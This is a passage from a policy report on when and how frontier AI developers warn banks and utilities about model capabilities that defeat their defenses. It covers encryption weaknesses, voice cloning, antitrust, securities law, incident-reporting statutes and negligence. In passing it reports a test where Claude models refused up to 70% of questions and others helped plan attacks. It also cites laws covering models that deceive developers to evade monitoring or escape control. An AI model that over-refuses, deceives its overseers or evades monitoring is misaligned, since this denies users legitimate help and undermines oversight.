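The developers could have reduced these problems by telling a few independent cryptographers at the same time as the government. Anthropic had done that with the lattice papers on November 16, and some of those experts soon helped form CIRG. If members of the group have also seen the secret findings, they haven't said so. A public statement from CIRG that it had checked the weaknesses and agreed with the official advice would have revealed no technical detail. It would have given foreign banks an assessment from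 people who don't work for an intelligence agency or sell AI models.

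## What a warning costs the developer, and what it earns

A developer that warns others about an obsolete defense gives away some of its secrets, and it loses sales if it also delays a release. It can also profit, because a warning about a powerful model advertises the model. These incentives affect how early developers warn others and whether banks and utilities believe them.

### What a warning gives away

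Even a vague warning is useful to rivals. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems, competitors learned that the model existed and roughly what it could do. They could also guess that OpenAI would release it soon. A warning may also lead customers to put off buying the current model.

The most dangerous thing a warning can reveal is that a result is possible. Suppose a hostile government could search for a weakness in an encryption method at a cost of $10 million, and success would be worth $100 million to it. If it puts the chance of success at 5%, the expected payoff is $5 million, less than the search would cost, so it doesn't search. If a warning with no mathematics in it convinces the government that the chance is 50%, the expected payoff rises to $50 million and the search becomes worthwhile.

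The December statements may have had this effect, because they revealed that two companies had already succeeded. Outsiders also tried to work out which methods were weak. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the programming language Go, concluded from the NSA's advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for encryption and signatures, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Critics replied that the NSA had dropped one of these curves from its own list years earlier (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). Valsorda may be wrong, but an attacker can follow up several guesses.

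People who knew part of the secret added more clues. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote on X that his company had been briefed, and told readers to assume that the discoveries affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Asked whether 2,048-bit RSA had been broken, he replied that there were worse things, and later deleted the reply. The next morning Cloudflare moved the date for finishing its own migration from 2029 to 2027. Torpey also relayed a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, including the two behind RSA and elliptic curves.

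Those two problems are the obvious ones to examine, so experts probably learned little from the report. But a developer that plans a vague warning should expect the people it briefs to reveal more than its official statement does.

### Why one developer gains little by waiting alone

A developer can give defenders time by delaying its model, but a rival may not wait. In an invented example, developers A and B both have a new model that defeats some defense, and defenders need four months to replace that defense. Customers will spend $800 million on the two models. If A and B release on the same day, whether now or in four months, each earns $400 million. If only one waits, it earns $200 million and the other earns $600 million. Each developer therefore earns $200 million more by releasing now, whether or not the other waits.

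| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A earns $400 million and B $400 million. Defenders finish in time. | A earns $200 million and B $600 million. Defenders finish too late. |
| **A releases now** | A earns $600 million and B $200 million. Defenders finish too late. | A earns $400 million and B $400 million. Defenders finish too late. |

Whatever B does, A earns $200 million more by releasing now. B is in the same position, so both release now. Each then earns $400 million, the same as if both had waited, but the defenders go unprotected for four months.

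If developer A waits but its competitor B doesn't, defenders benefit only to the extent that B's model is weaker or better protected. That happened in April, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview within weeks but came with strict safeguards. Still, it is risky to rely on a competitor for this.

A promise by both developers to wait changes the outcome only if breaking it is expensive. In this example, any penalty above $200 million would make waiting the better choice for each of them, whatever the other did. A law could impose such a penalty, and the fear of lawsuits might have a similar effect. Neither would help if a third developer outside the agreement released an equivalent model in the second month.

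The developers would also have to agree on when the four months begin. Neither can see when the other discovered a capability, so a waiting period that starts with the discovery would be easy to cheat. A period that starts with a public warning would be much easier to check, and it would also reward early warnings, because a developer that warned sooner could sell sooner. Some developers might then issue warnings about almost everything to start the waiting period as early as possible.

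The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in a New York Times essay in December, doubted that developers need any such arrangement. Tufekci argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI were so worried, they could slow down on their own, since they lead the field. Parekh (2026), in *The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic*, added that Anthropic did slow down for six weeks, while asking for a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days.

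The example is a fair defense of Anthropic, because a company can sincerely want everyone to wait and still lose heavily by waiting alone. It doesn't explain why the two leading companies haven't agreed to wait together, though competition law may be part of the reason.

### What competing developers may agree on and share

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. If two leading developers privately agreed to hold back their products for months, a court might see that as an agreement to limit supply, which is among the violations that competition law treats most severely.

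Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust liability if they agree to delay a release. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers could try to distinguish a short delay for a specific security repair from a ban on bidding, but few companies would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

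Developers still have safer options. Each can set and publish its own waiting period, and they can lobby together for a law that binds everyone. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961, even when the law would hurt the lobbyists' competitors. That gives developers a respectable reason to ask for legislation, but Tufekci suspects another, that the rules they propose would mainly hold back smaller and foreign rivals without making anyone safer. A sensible rule would therefore apply only to models with a dangerous capability, regardless of the developer's size.

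Developers can also exchange technical information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break it. Sharing prices or business plans carries more legal risk, and so may sharing a release date, which is close to a business plan.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provides a channel for this kind of exchange. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models (such as ways around safeguards), threats from people who attack or misuse the models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

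The agreement could help a rival prepare safeguards, but banks and water companies aren't parties to it. They hear about a dangerous capability only if a member or a government decides to tell them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. The Decoder reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons with little resistance, while OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test to avoid making false statements. Competitors can evidently exchange unflattering results, but all of these models were already on sale. An exchange that gave defenders more time would have to cover unreleased models, which companies least want rivals to see.

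### "Buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists"

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said in November that paying for frontier AI models to defend against cyber threats was like "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists." He was speaking soon after a major outage in the bank's consumer business, and the Financial Times reported the remark on December 6. According to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"*, executives at two other major banks felt the same resentment. JPMorgan was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so it had been among the first to get Anthropic's help.

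Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026) reports a more specific complaint from an unnamed bank chief, whose bank had reportedly switched to cheaper models for almost everything except work on the cyber weaknesses that frontier developers had exposed. The danger therefore kept this bank using the expensive models.

Banks' largest new expense may be encryption. Boston Consulting Group estimates that a rushed move to post-quantum methods would cost the banking industry $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly one. The extra $13 billion is worth spending only if it is less than the expected loss from attackers arriving before an orderly move would finish. If the probability of that is one in ten, the attackers would have to cause more than $130 billion in losses. Banks can't estimate that probability well while the details of the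 weaknesses are secret.

A senior executive at a large US bank expects the upgrade to cost more than the bank will save by using AI, according to *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times' reporting. But part of the extra cost comes from the banks' own delay. They had known for years that quantum computers would force them to replace their encryption, and many had barely begun. Hong Kong's banking regulator gave its banks a preliminary readiness score of 2.3 out of 10, and only 8% of banks in the European Union had a plan for the change.

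Dimon's comparison is also somewhat unfair. An arsonist starts the fire, but the weaknesses in encryption had always existed, as Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out, and Anthropic didn't write the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Developers have, however, made such weaknesses much cheaper to find. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) noted that the companies behind the August letter were still building models that could carry out the attacks they predicted. The day before the letter came out, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face.

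Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the banks by pointing to steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", such as delaying the release of Mythos. Developers also argue that rivals will soon reach the same capabilities, so one company stopping would not make defenders safer.

Events in 2026 largely support them, since rivals caught up with Mythos Preview within months. Even Tufekci accepts that pausing the leading developers wouldn't stop others from finding the same weaknesses in encryption. This is a good reason for a developer to look for weaknesses and warn people about them, but it does little to justify charging those people full price for the repairs.

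### Telling a warning from a sales pitch

A developer can believe its own warning and still profit from it, so it's more useful for a bank to ask whether the developer would have acted the same way if it didn't believe the warning.

Delaying a release is some evidence that a developer's warning is sincere, because delay usually costs money. But restricting access also attracts attention. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Parmy Olson wrote that the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs had created "invaluable publicity" for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

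Free access is also ambiguous evidence of a developer's motives, since companies often give away samples of what they want to sell. Glasswing partners got generous credits but had to pay once those ran out. Money for software maintainers, of which Anthropic gave much less, is better evidence because they can spend it on their own time instead of on the developer's model.

Outside confirmation can make a developer's warning more credible, depending on who provides it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, as saying that AI had "crossed a threshold" and there was no going back. Grieco knows the subject, but Cisco was a Glasswing partner and sells security products, and his statement came out with Anthropic's announcement. The British government's AI Security Institute had no such interest, and its tests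 persuaded Olson that some of the hype was justified, at least for weakly defended companies.

It is also a good sign when others can follow the advice without buying anything from the developer. A bank could do so with OpenAI's advice to drop voice login. The advice to adopt post-quantum encryption passes this test for both AI developers, because NIST publishes the standards for anyone to use, though Cloudflare and other companies that endorsed the advice do sell network security. Advice to scan every program with a frontier model fails the test, even if it is right, because AI developers sell access to those models.

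Tufekci is most suspicious of Anthropic's conduct on Monday, November 30. A rumor that AI had broken RSA had been spreading for days, and some people were telling others to fill water jugs and print important documents. That morning Amodei called for more regulation of frontier AI, and Anthropic's share price jumped. The company said nothing about the rumor until evening, when it published the lattice papers, which were unrelated to RSA. Tufekci claims that Anthropic profited from a rumor it could have ended with a single post, not that it planned the panic.

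Ending the rumors may have been harder than that. Anthropic probably already knew about the secret weaknesses in encryption in use. If so, telling everyone not to worry would have been misleading, and denying only some of the rumors would have given outsiders a clue. Still, the company could have calmed some people without revealing the weaknesses by announcing on Sunday that the coming papers were about lattices and did not make any current standard breakable.

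Repeated alarms also make people less likely to take later warnings seriously. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, described a cycle in which rumors spread, prominent people make them worse, and officials then explain that the discovery is less serious than it sounded. The same thing happened in October with the PHP flaws, which turned out to be much harder to exploit than early warnings had suggested. A developer that will need people to act quickly on a future warning has a commercial interest in not alarming them needlessly now.

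### What happened to the price of bitcoin

Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to authorize payments, so investors had an obvious reason to worry about the December statements.

| 2026 | Price of one bitcoin | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, late evening | About $59,300 | Prince posts on X, after that day's official warnings |
| December 3, morning | About $50,900 | Lowest level since August 2024 |
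| December 3, later | About $54,300 | Partial recovery |
| December 5, early | Below $41,000 | The day of the joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| December 7 | About $46,500 | |

Bitcoin fell about 14% on December 2 and 3, and the cryptocurrency market as a whole lost about $200 billion in 24 hours, according to Reuters figures that Torpey cites. The recovery figure comes from *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The Korea Times. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that by early Saturday the price had dropped to about half its November 4 level. The figure for December 7 comes from Tangermann's *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (2026).

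James Butterfill, head of research at the investment company CoinShares, thought fears about encryption were driving Thursday's selling "in significant part", according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Other things made the fall worse. As prices fell, exchanges closed more than $2 billion of bitcoin positions that investors had bought with borrowed money, which forced more selling. Four wallets inactive since around 2010 also moved their coins that day.

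Bitcoin had already been falling since September. In late October, North Korean agents stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance (Pringle, 2026, *Jamie Dimon says using AI for protection...*). The encryption warnings therefore probably caused much of the overnight drop but only part of the longer decline.

Much of the 14% drop came after Prince's posts, even though the US agencies had already issued their reassurance. Prince, an executive who had been briefed, seems to have influenced the price more than the government's carefully worded statement did, although investors may have just needed a few hours to react to the official news.

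Some of the selling was reasoned rather than panicked. The bank Standard Chartered halved its forecast for bitcoin's 2027 price to $100,000 because nobody is in charge of the network and its users may be slow to agree on new encryption. In the timing condition, Bitcoin's migration time *m* is long, so even a distant threat is a reason to value bitcoin less.

Other investors made money on December 3, when shares in the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 14% and those in F5 rose 18%, according to Parekh. Anthropic's shares had closed at a record by the weekend.

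### Private warnings from a company on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, so US securities law now affects whom it can warn in private. The law mainly covers material information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. A discovery about encryption could easily qualify. The company in that case had falsely denied holding merger talks. A listed company can often keep a secret, but it can't mislead investors by denying it. This gave Anthropic another reason to be careful on November 30.

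Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") forbids a listed company from privately giving material information to brokers, investment managers and shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If the company tells them deliberately, it has to tell the public at the same time. If an executive reveals something by accident, the company generally has 24 hours or until the next trading day, whichever is later, to tell the public.

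The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which adopted the rule in 2000, explained that it doesn't cover talks with government agencies or ordinary business dealings with customers and suppliers. It also exempts anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. Anthropic can therefore tell the NSA about a weakness without telling shareholders. Warning a bank's security team is probably fine too, but large banks also own brokers and investment managers, so Anthropic would be wise to get a signed confidentiality agreement first. An embargo like those security researchers already use would work.

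People who hear the warning also take a legal risk if they trade on it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) that it is fraud to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, even if the trader has no connection with the company whose shares are involved. Under SEC rules, a promise of confidentiality can create that duty. An engineer who learned of the December statements under an embargo and bought CrowdStrike shares would therefore have taken a serious legal risk. The rise in those shares is not evidence that anyone did this. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has a similar rule for commodities, and it treats bitcoin as one. Prince said that he held no cryptocurrency, which would help protect a briefed executive from suspicion of trading on the warning.

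These rules are hard to reconcile with the demand that recipients be free to pass on urgent warnings. Suppose Anthropic lets a large bank warn a small one, and the small bank promises nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983) that a tip recipient's liability depends on whether the person who gave the tip breached a duty for personal benefit. The large bank had permission and gained nothing, so the small bank's traders might be free to trade on the warning.

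The large bank could close this gap by asking the small one for the same promise of confidentiality, but that takes time and becomes impractical with thousands of banks. A public notice is simpler at that scale. Until the notice appears, a developer should keep a dated list of everyone it has told and, from the day of the discovery, forbid its staff to trade the developer's shares, shares in security companies or cryptocurrency.

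## What the law requires, and proposals for a duty to warn

None of the main American or European AI laws clearly requires a frontier developer to warn a bank or grid operator, before releasing a new model, that the model will defeat one of their defenses. Developers must report some events to governments, but mostly after someone has been harmed. Warning the bank or grid operator earlier is largely voluntary.

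| Law | What a company must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours |
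| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws in its own products that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a first notice |

### What the states count as an incident

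The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is also a critical safety incident if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The only other kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about.

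That term covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same definitions. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). If an incident poses an imminent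 risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer only 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority.

Discovering a dangerous ability in testing is not an incident under any of these laws. They probably would not have covered OpenAI's Voice Engine at all, because it produced only speech and almost certainly needed far less computing than the threshold. If a criminal used a larger model to clone voices and rob bank customers, the criminal would be supervising the crime, so the "without meaningful human oversight" condition would not be met.

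The laws probably wouldn't cover the secret weaknesses in encryption either, because researchers were directing the models that found them and nobody is known to have been harmed.

A model that can hack on its own fits the law better, since an unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to publish summaries of how they assessed such risks. But they can publish on the day they release the model, which is too late for defenders to prepare.

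A restricted access program might require the developer to publish its summary earlier. The states count a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless they have access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A software company that uses a model to search its own code is arguably doing more than evaluating the model. If a court agreed, the developer would have to publish its summary by the time the first partners started work, possibly months before the public release. The summary still wouldn't have to name a defense, and the developer could remove details to protect public safety.

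The rule on theft leaves a worse gap. If a spy copies a model's weights, defenders lose their head start immediately, but these state laws don't require the developer to report the theft unless someone is hurt.

### How a state report might reach a bank

New York's law comes closest to getting warnings to banks, because the office that receives incident reports is part of the state's financial regulator. Large developers must also send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The office may share the reports and summaries with other government bodies, but it has no duty to pass warnings on to banks.

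Developers could also create an enforceable duty for themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer promised in its framework to tell financial regulators about certain capabilities 60 days before a release, the attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise.

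This reform would be useful and impose little burden, but it would be weak. A developer can change its framework and publish the reasons up to 30 days later, and a $1 million fine is small compared with the sales at stake in a major release. Cautious lawyers may also respond to the threat of a fine by advising developers to promise nothing.

An employee who thinks a warning is overdue has some protection in California. A developer can't punish an employee whose job includes handling safety incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This provision doesn't protect an employee who warns a bank directly.

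### European law

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a powerful model before its training ends. But the notice is mainly meant to establish that the extra duties apply, and the developer doesn't have to list the defenses that the model could beat.

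Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A serious incident is an event that has led to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. A forecast that a power company's defenses will fail is not an incident under this definition.

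The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, so it is much more useful than the American rules for judging how long a head start will last.

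Under the code, signatories also normally give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time it goes on sale. In their safety frameworks, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. This is the closest current rules come to requiring a warning based on a forecast. But the estimates go to the AI Office. Signatories don't have to contact a bank, for example, and they have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

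The Cyber Resilience Act instead regulates products that contain software. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, and a fuller one within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also tell affected users how to protect themselves.

That last duty is what a bank needs, but it falls on the wrong company and starts too late. The act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include any exploitable weakness, so the maker of a voice login product might have to tell its customers, but only once criminals were using cloned voices to get past it. The developer of the cloning model has no such duty, because the weakness is in someone else's product.

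Article 15 lets anyone voluntarily report a flaw in a product, or a threat that could change how risky the product is. A developer with evidence that its model defeats a product on the European market could therefore already report this through an official channel.

### The federal order and the September accord

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they give it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

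These 30 days come before the partners get access, so they can delay the defenders' work. If a model has a six-month head start and the government uses its full 30 days, the partners lose about a sixth of the time they could have spent on repairs. The review may be worth the delay if officials use it to find the right partners. Officials could also avoid much of the loss by letting software makers start during the review.

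The order directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help small defenders such as community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearing house, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Treasury already works closely with banks, so the clearing house could also pass on other kinds of warning, but the order limits its task to software flaws.

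The definition of a covered model has a similar limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that it depends on a classified assessment of what a model can do in cyber operations. The definition may therefore exclude a model that can imitate a bank's customers but can't hack into the bank.

The order doesn't require developers to take part, and it rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reported that the administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it as of September 10. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reasonably called for such decisions to rest on evidence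 people can verify rather than on faith in institutions.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, have an internal team check the controls, hire outside auditors and put a board committee in charge of oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements, and none of the four commitments involves warning people whose defenses are about to fail.

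### Could a bank sue for negligence?

New York's RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits for violations of the Act itself, but both it and the California law preserve rights under existing law. A bank that lost money after a developer kept quiet would have to show that the developer owed it a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates.

Lack of care might be the easiest part to prove. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability *P* and size *L* of the loss it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

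B < P × L

Suppose a warning would cost a developer $1 million, including the value of the secrets it gives away, and has a 1 in 50 chance of preventing a $500 million loss. Then *P* × *L* is $10 million, so a reasonable developer would give the warning. But a court would make this calculation only if the developer owed the bank a duty.

A company's duty to warn is usually owed to the users of its product. The company can reach them most easily, for example with a label, and they can change how they use the product. Warning users often protects bystanders too. If a carmaker tells drivers that their brakes may fail, pedestrians are safer.

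That reasoning fails when the dangerous user is a criminal. Telling fraudsters that a voice model can get past a bank's login would advertise the model to them. Only a warning to the bank would help, and the bank may never have bought anything from the developer.

One can reasonably argue that the duty should extend to such a bank, because the developer creates the danger by releasing the model, profits from the release, and knows about the danger first. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable after its contest led teenage listeners to race along a freeway and force another driver off the road. The station's own conduct had created the risk, so it couldn't escape liability by blaming the listeners. A year later, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the same court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone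 whom a patient seriously threatens, which may mean warning the victim.

The main obstacle is the number of possible victims, because courts are reluctant to make a company responsible for strangers' crimes against an almost unlimited group of people. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighborhood, and he then killed one. California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn the neighborhood, because the offender had not threatened an identifiable victim. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people shot with illegal handguns sued the manufacturers over how they had sold the guns. New York's highest court took a similar view, fearing unlimited liability.

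A developer could make this argument about voice cloning, which threatens anyone whose bank identifies customers by voice. The argument would be less convincing if the developer had tested its model against one supplier's product and knew which banks used that product. Those banks would be much like the named victim in *Tarasoff*, although the developer has no relationship with a criminal comparable to a therapist's with a patient. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its users and close their accounts, but one that publishes the weights can do neither. A rule based on control might therefore favor companies that publish their weights.

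Under American law, negligence claims are also much harder to win when the victim has only lost money than when the victim has been injured or had property damaged. After hackers stole card details from the Schnucks grocery chain, banks sued the chain for the cost of replacing cards and repaying customers. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 2018. A hospital patient injured after an attack would have a stronger claim than a bank.

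Even a sympathetic court would need proof that a warning would have changed the outcome. Banks kept voice login for years after OpenAI advised them to drop it, which would help a developer argue that another warning would have made no difference. The thief might also have used a rival's model.

Product liability law offers little more help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but companies can't, so a bank would get nothing. In the United States, the usual product claims would also depend on whether software is a product and whether the bank's loss was purely financial.

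Some American courts recognize a duty to warn after a sale, and its conditions would be a good model for a new law. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, says a seller should warn when it knows, or should know, of a substantial risk. The people at risk must be identifiable and probably unaware of the danger, it must be possible to give them a warning they can act on, and the danger must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them. When an AI model finds an unknown flaw in a program, the program's maintainers easily meet these conditions. Banks with voice login met most of the conditions in early 2022, but by 2024 they could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

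Legislators may instead reduce developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published safety documents. That would remove most of the pressure that negligence law could put on a developer that is careless but not reckless. A better bill would protect developers that warn a regulator in time.

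### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A law can avoid the problem of unlimited victims by requiring every warning to go to a single recipient. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed an information clearing house to collect evidence of AI capabilities that could endanger the public or help protect it. Developers and others who found such a capability would report it, some voluntarily and some because the law required it. The clearing house would pass the important reports to defenders, who would analyze them further and respond.

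Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee proposed in *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security And Public Safety* that Congress fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, to receive, sort and distribute the reports. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the memo, described a response organized like the existing system, in which each critical sector has a federal agency responsible for it.

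If a developer found that its model could pass voice checks, it would send its test results to the bureau, whose staff would review the evidence and decide how urgent the problem was. They could then alert the Treasury, the lead agency for finance, which could bring together banks and the suppliers of their login software. A report about power grids would go to the Energy Department, and one about water to the Environmental Protection Agency.

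This plan fills the largest gap in current law because a discovery, rather than an injury, would trigger the report. The developer also wouldn't need to know which of thousands of banks use a particular defense. The United States had part of such a system when the IAPS team was writing. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025, so any new scheme would need either a law or the developers' cooperation.

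One objection is that the clearing house would send out too many false alarms. Suppose it received 200 reports a year, ten of which described a real threat. If its staff recognized nine of those ten but also passed on a tenth of the other 190, defenders would get 28 alerts, 19 of them wrong. That error rate may be acceptable when the advice is to check an update, but it would make an expensive replacement much harder to justify. Each alert should therefore include the likelihood of the threat and the likely consequences of waiting.

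Leaks are a more serious problem. A database of everything that unreleased models can break would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. If each of ten recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10%. With 200 recipients, it would be 87%. The clearing house should therefore send technical evidence to a few people who can make a repair, and a short notice to everyone else. It also doesn't need to store attack instructions.

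The government that runs the clearing house would gain a lot of power over other countries. It could delay a warning to foreign banks while its spies used the weakness, as some already suspect happened with the encryption findings of 2026. A law could reduce this danger by setting a date after which the developer may warn other governments itself, and by requiring an independent body to review any longer delay. These protections would not satisfy a country that distrusts the United States, but they would leave it better off than having no deadline.

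Developers of open-weight models may also ignore the scheme, especially if they work abroad. Reports from outsiders would partly fill this gap, since anyone can test a model once it is available for download, but by then attackers can download it too.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a different kind of reporting center. It would route reports of flaws in AI systems, such as a trick that gets past the safeguards of several chatbots, to the developers and others who can reduce those flaws. The clearing house that IAPS wants would instead handle cases where the AI works well and someone else's defense fails. Biology may need a separate channel, because the government and industry have no established way to share such information, as War on the Rocks argued in an article on fears of a "Bio Mythos" moment.

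### Better tools for defenders and time to adapt

A warning alone doesn't help a defender who lacks the means to act on it. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper by IAPS researchers, proposes "differential access", which means giving defenders more powerful AI security tools than attackers can get, or giving them the tools sooner. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities, vet users of riskier ones, and refuse access to the most dangerous ones by default. Defenders would get priority even at the strictest level.

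Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak apply versions of this idea to software. The idea is less useful for voice login, because a bank only has to learn once that cloned voices get through. After that, it needs money and a replacement login method.

Critics could object that vetting favors large American companies, as it did in Project Glasswing. Reserving places for suppliers that serve many small hospitals or banks would reduce this unfairness, but it would not help a hospital whose foreign supplier had been refused access.

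Helen Toner argues more broadly that governments should use the "adaptation buffer", the time before a new AI capability spreads widely, to make society more resilient instead of trying to stop the spread permanently. A permanent ban would require steadily more intrusive controls as the capability got cheaper. Maintaining a buffer is much less demanding, because authorities have to slow the spread only for as long as defenders need.

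The weakness of this idea is that nobody can guarantee how long the buffer will last. Attackers could download a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within six months, which is enough time to patch a browser but not to change how banks identify customers. Governments would therefore have to fund the replacement of old systems before a dangerous model is available. Legislators find it hard to pay for protection against something that hasn't happened, and some of the money would be spent on guarding against threats that never appear.

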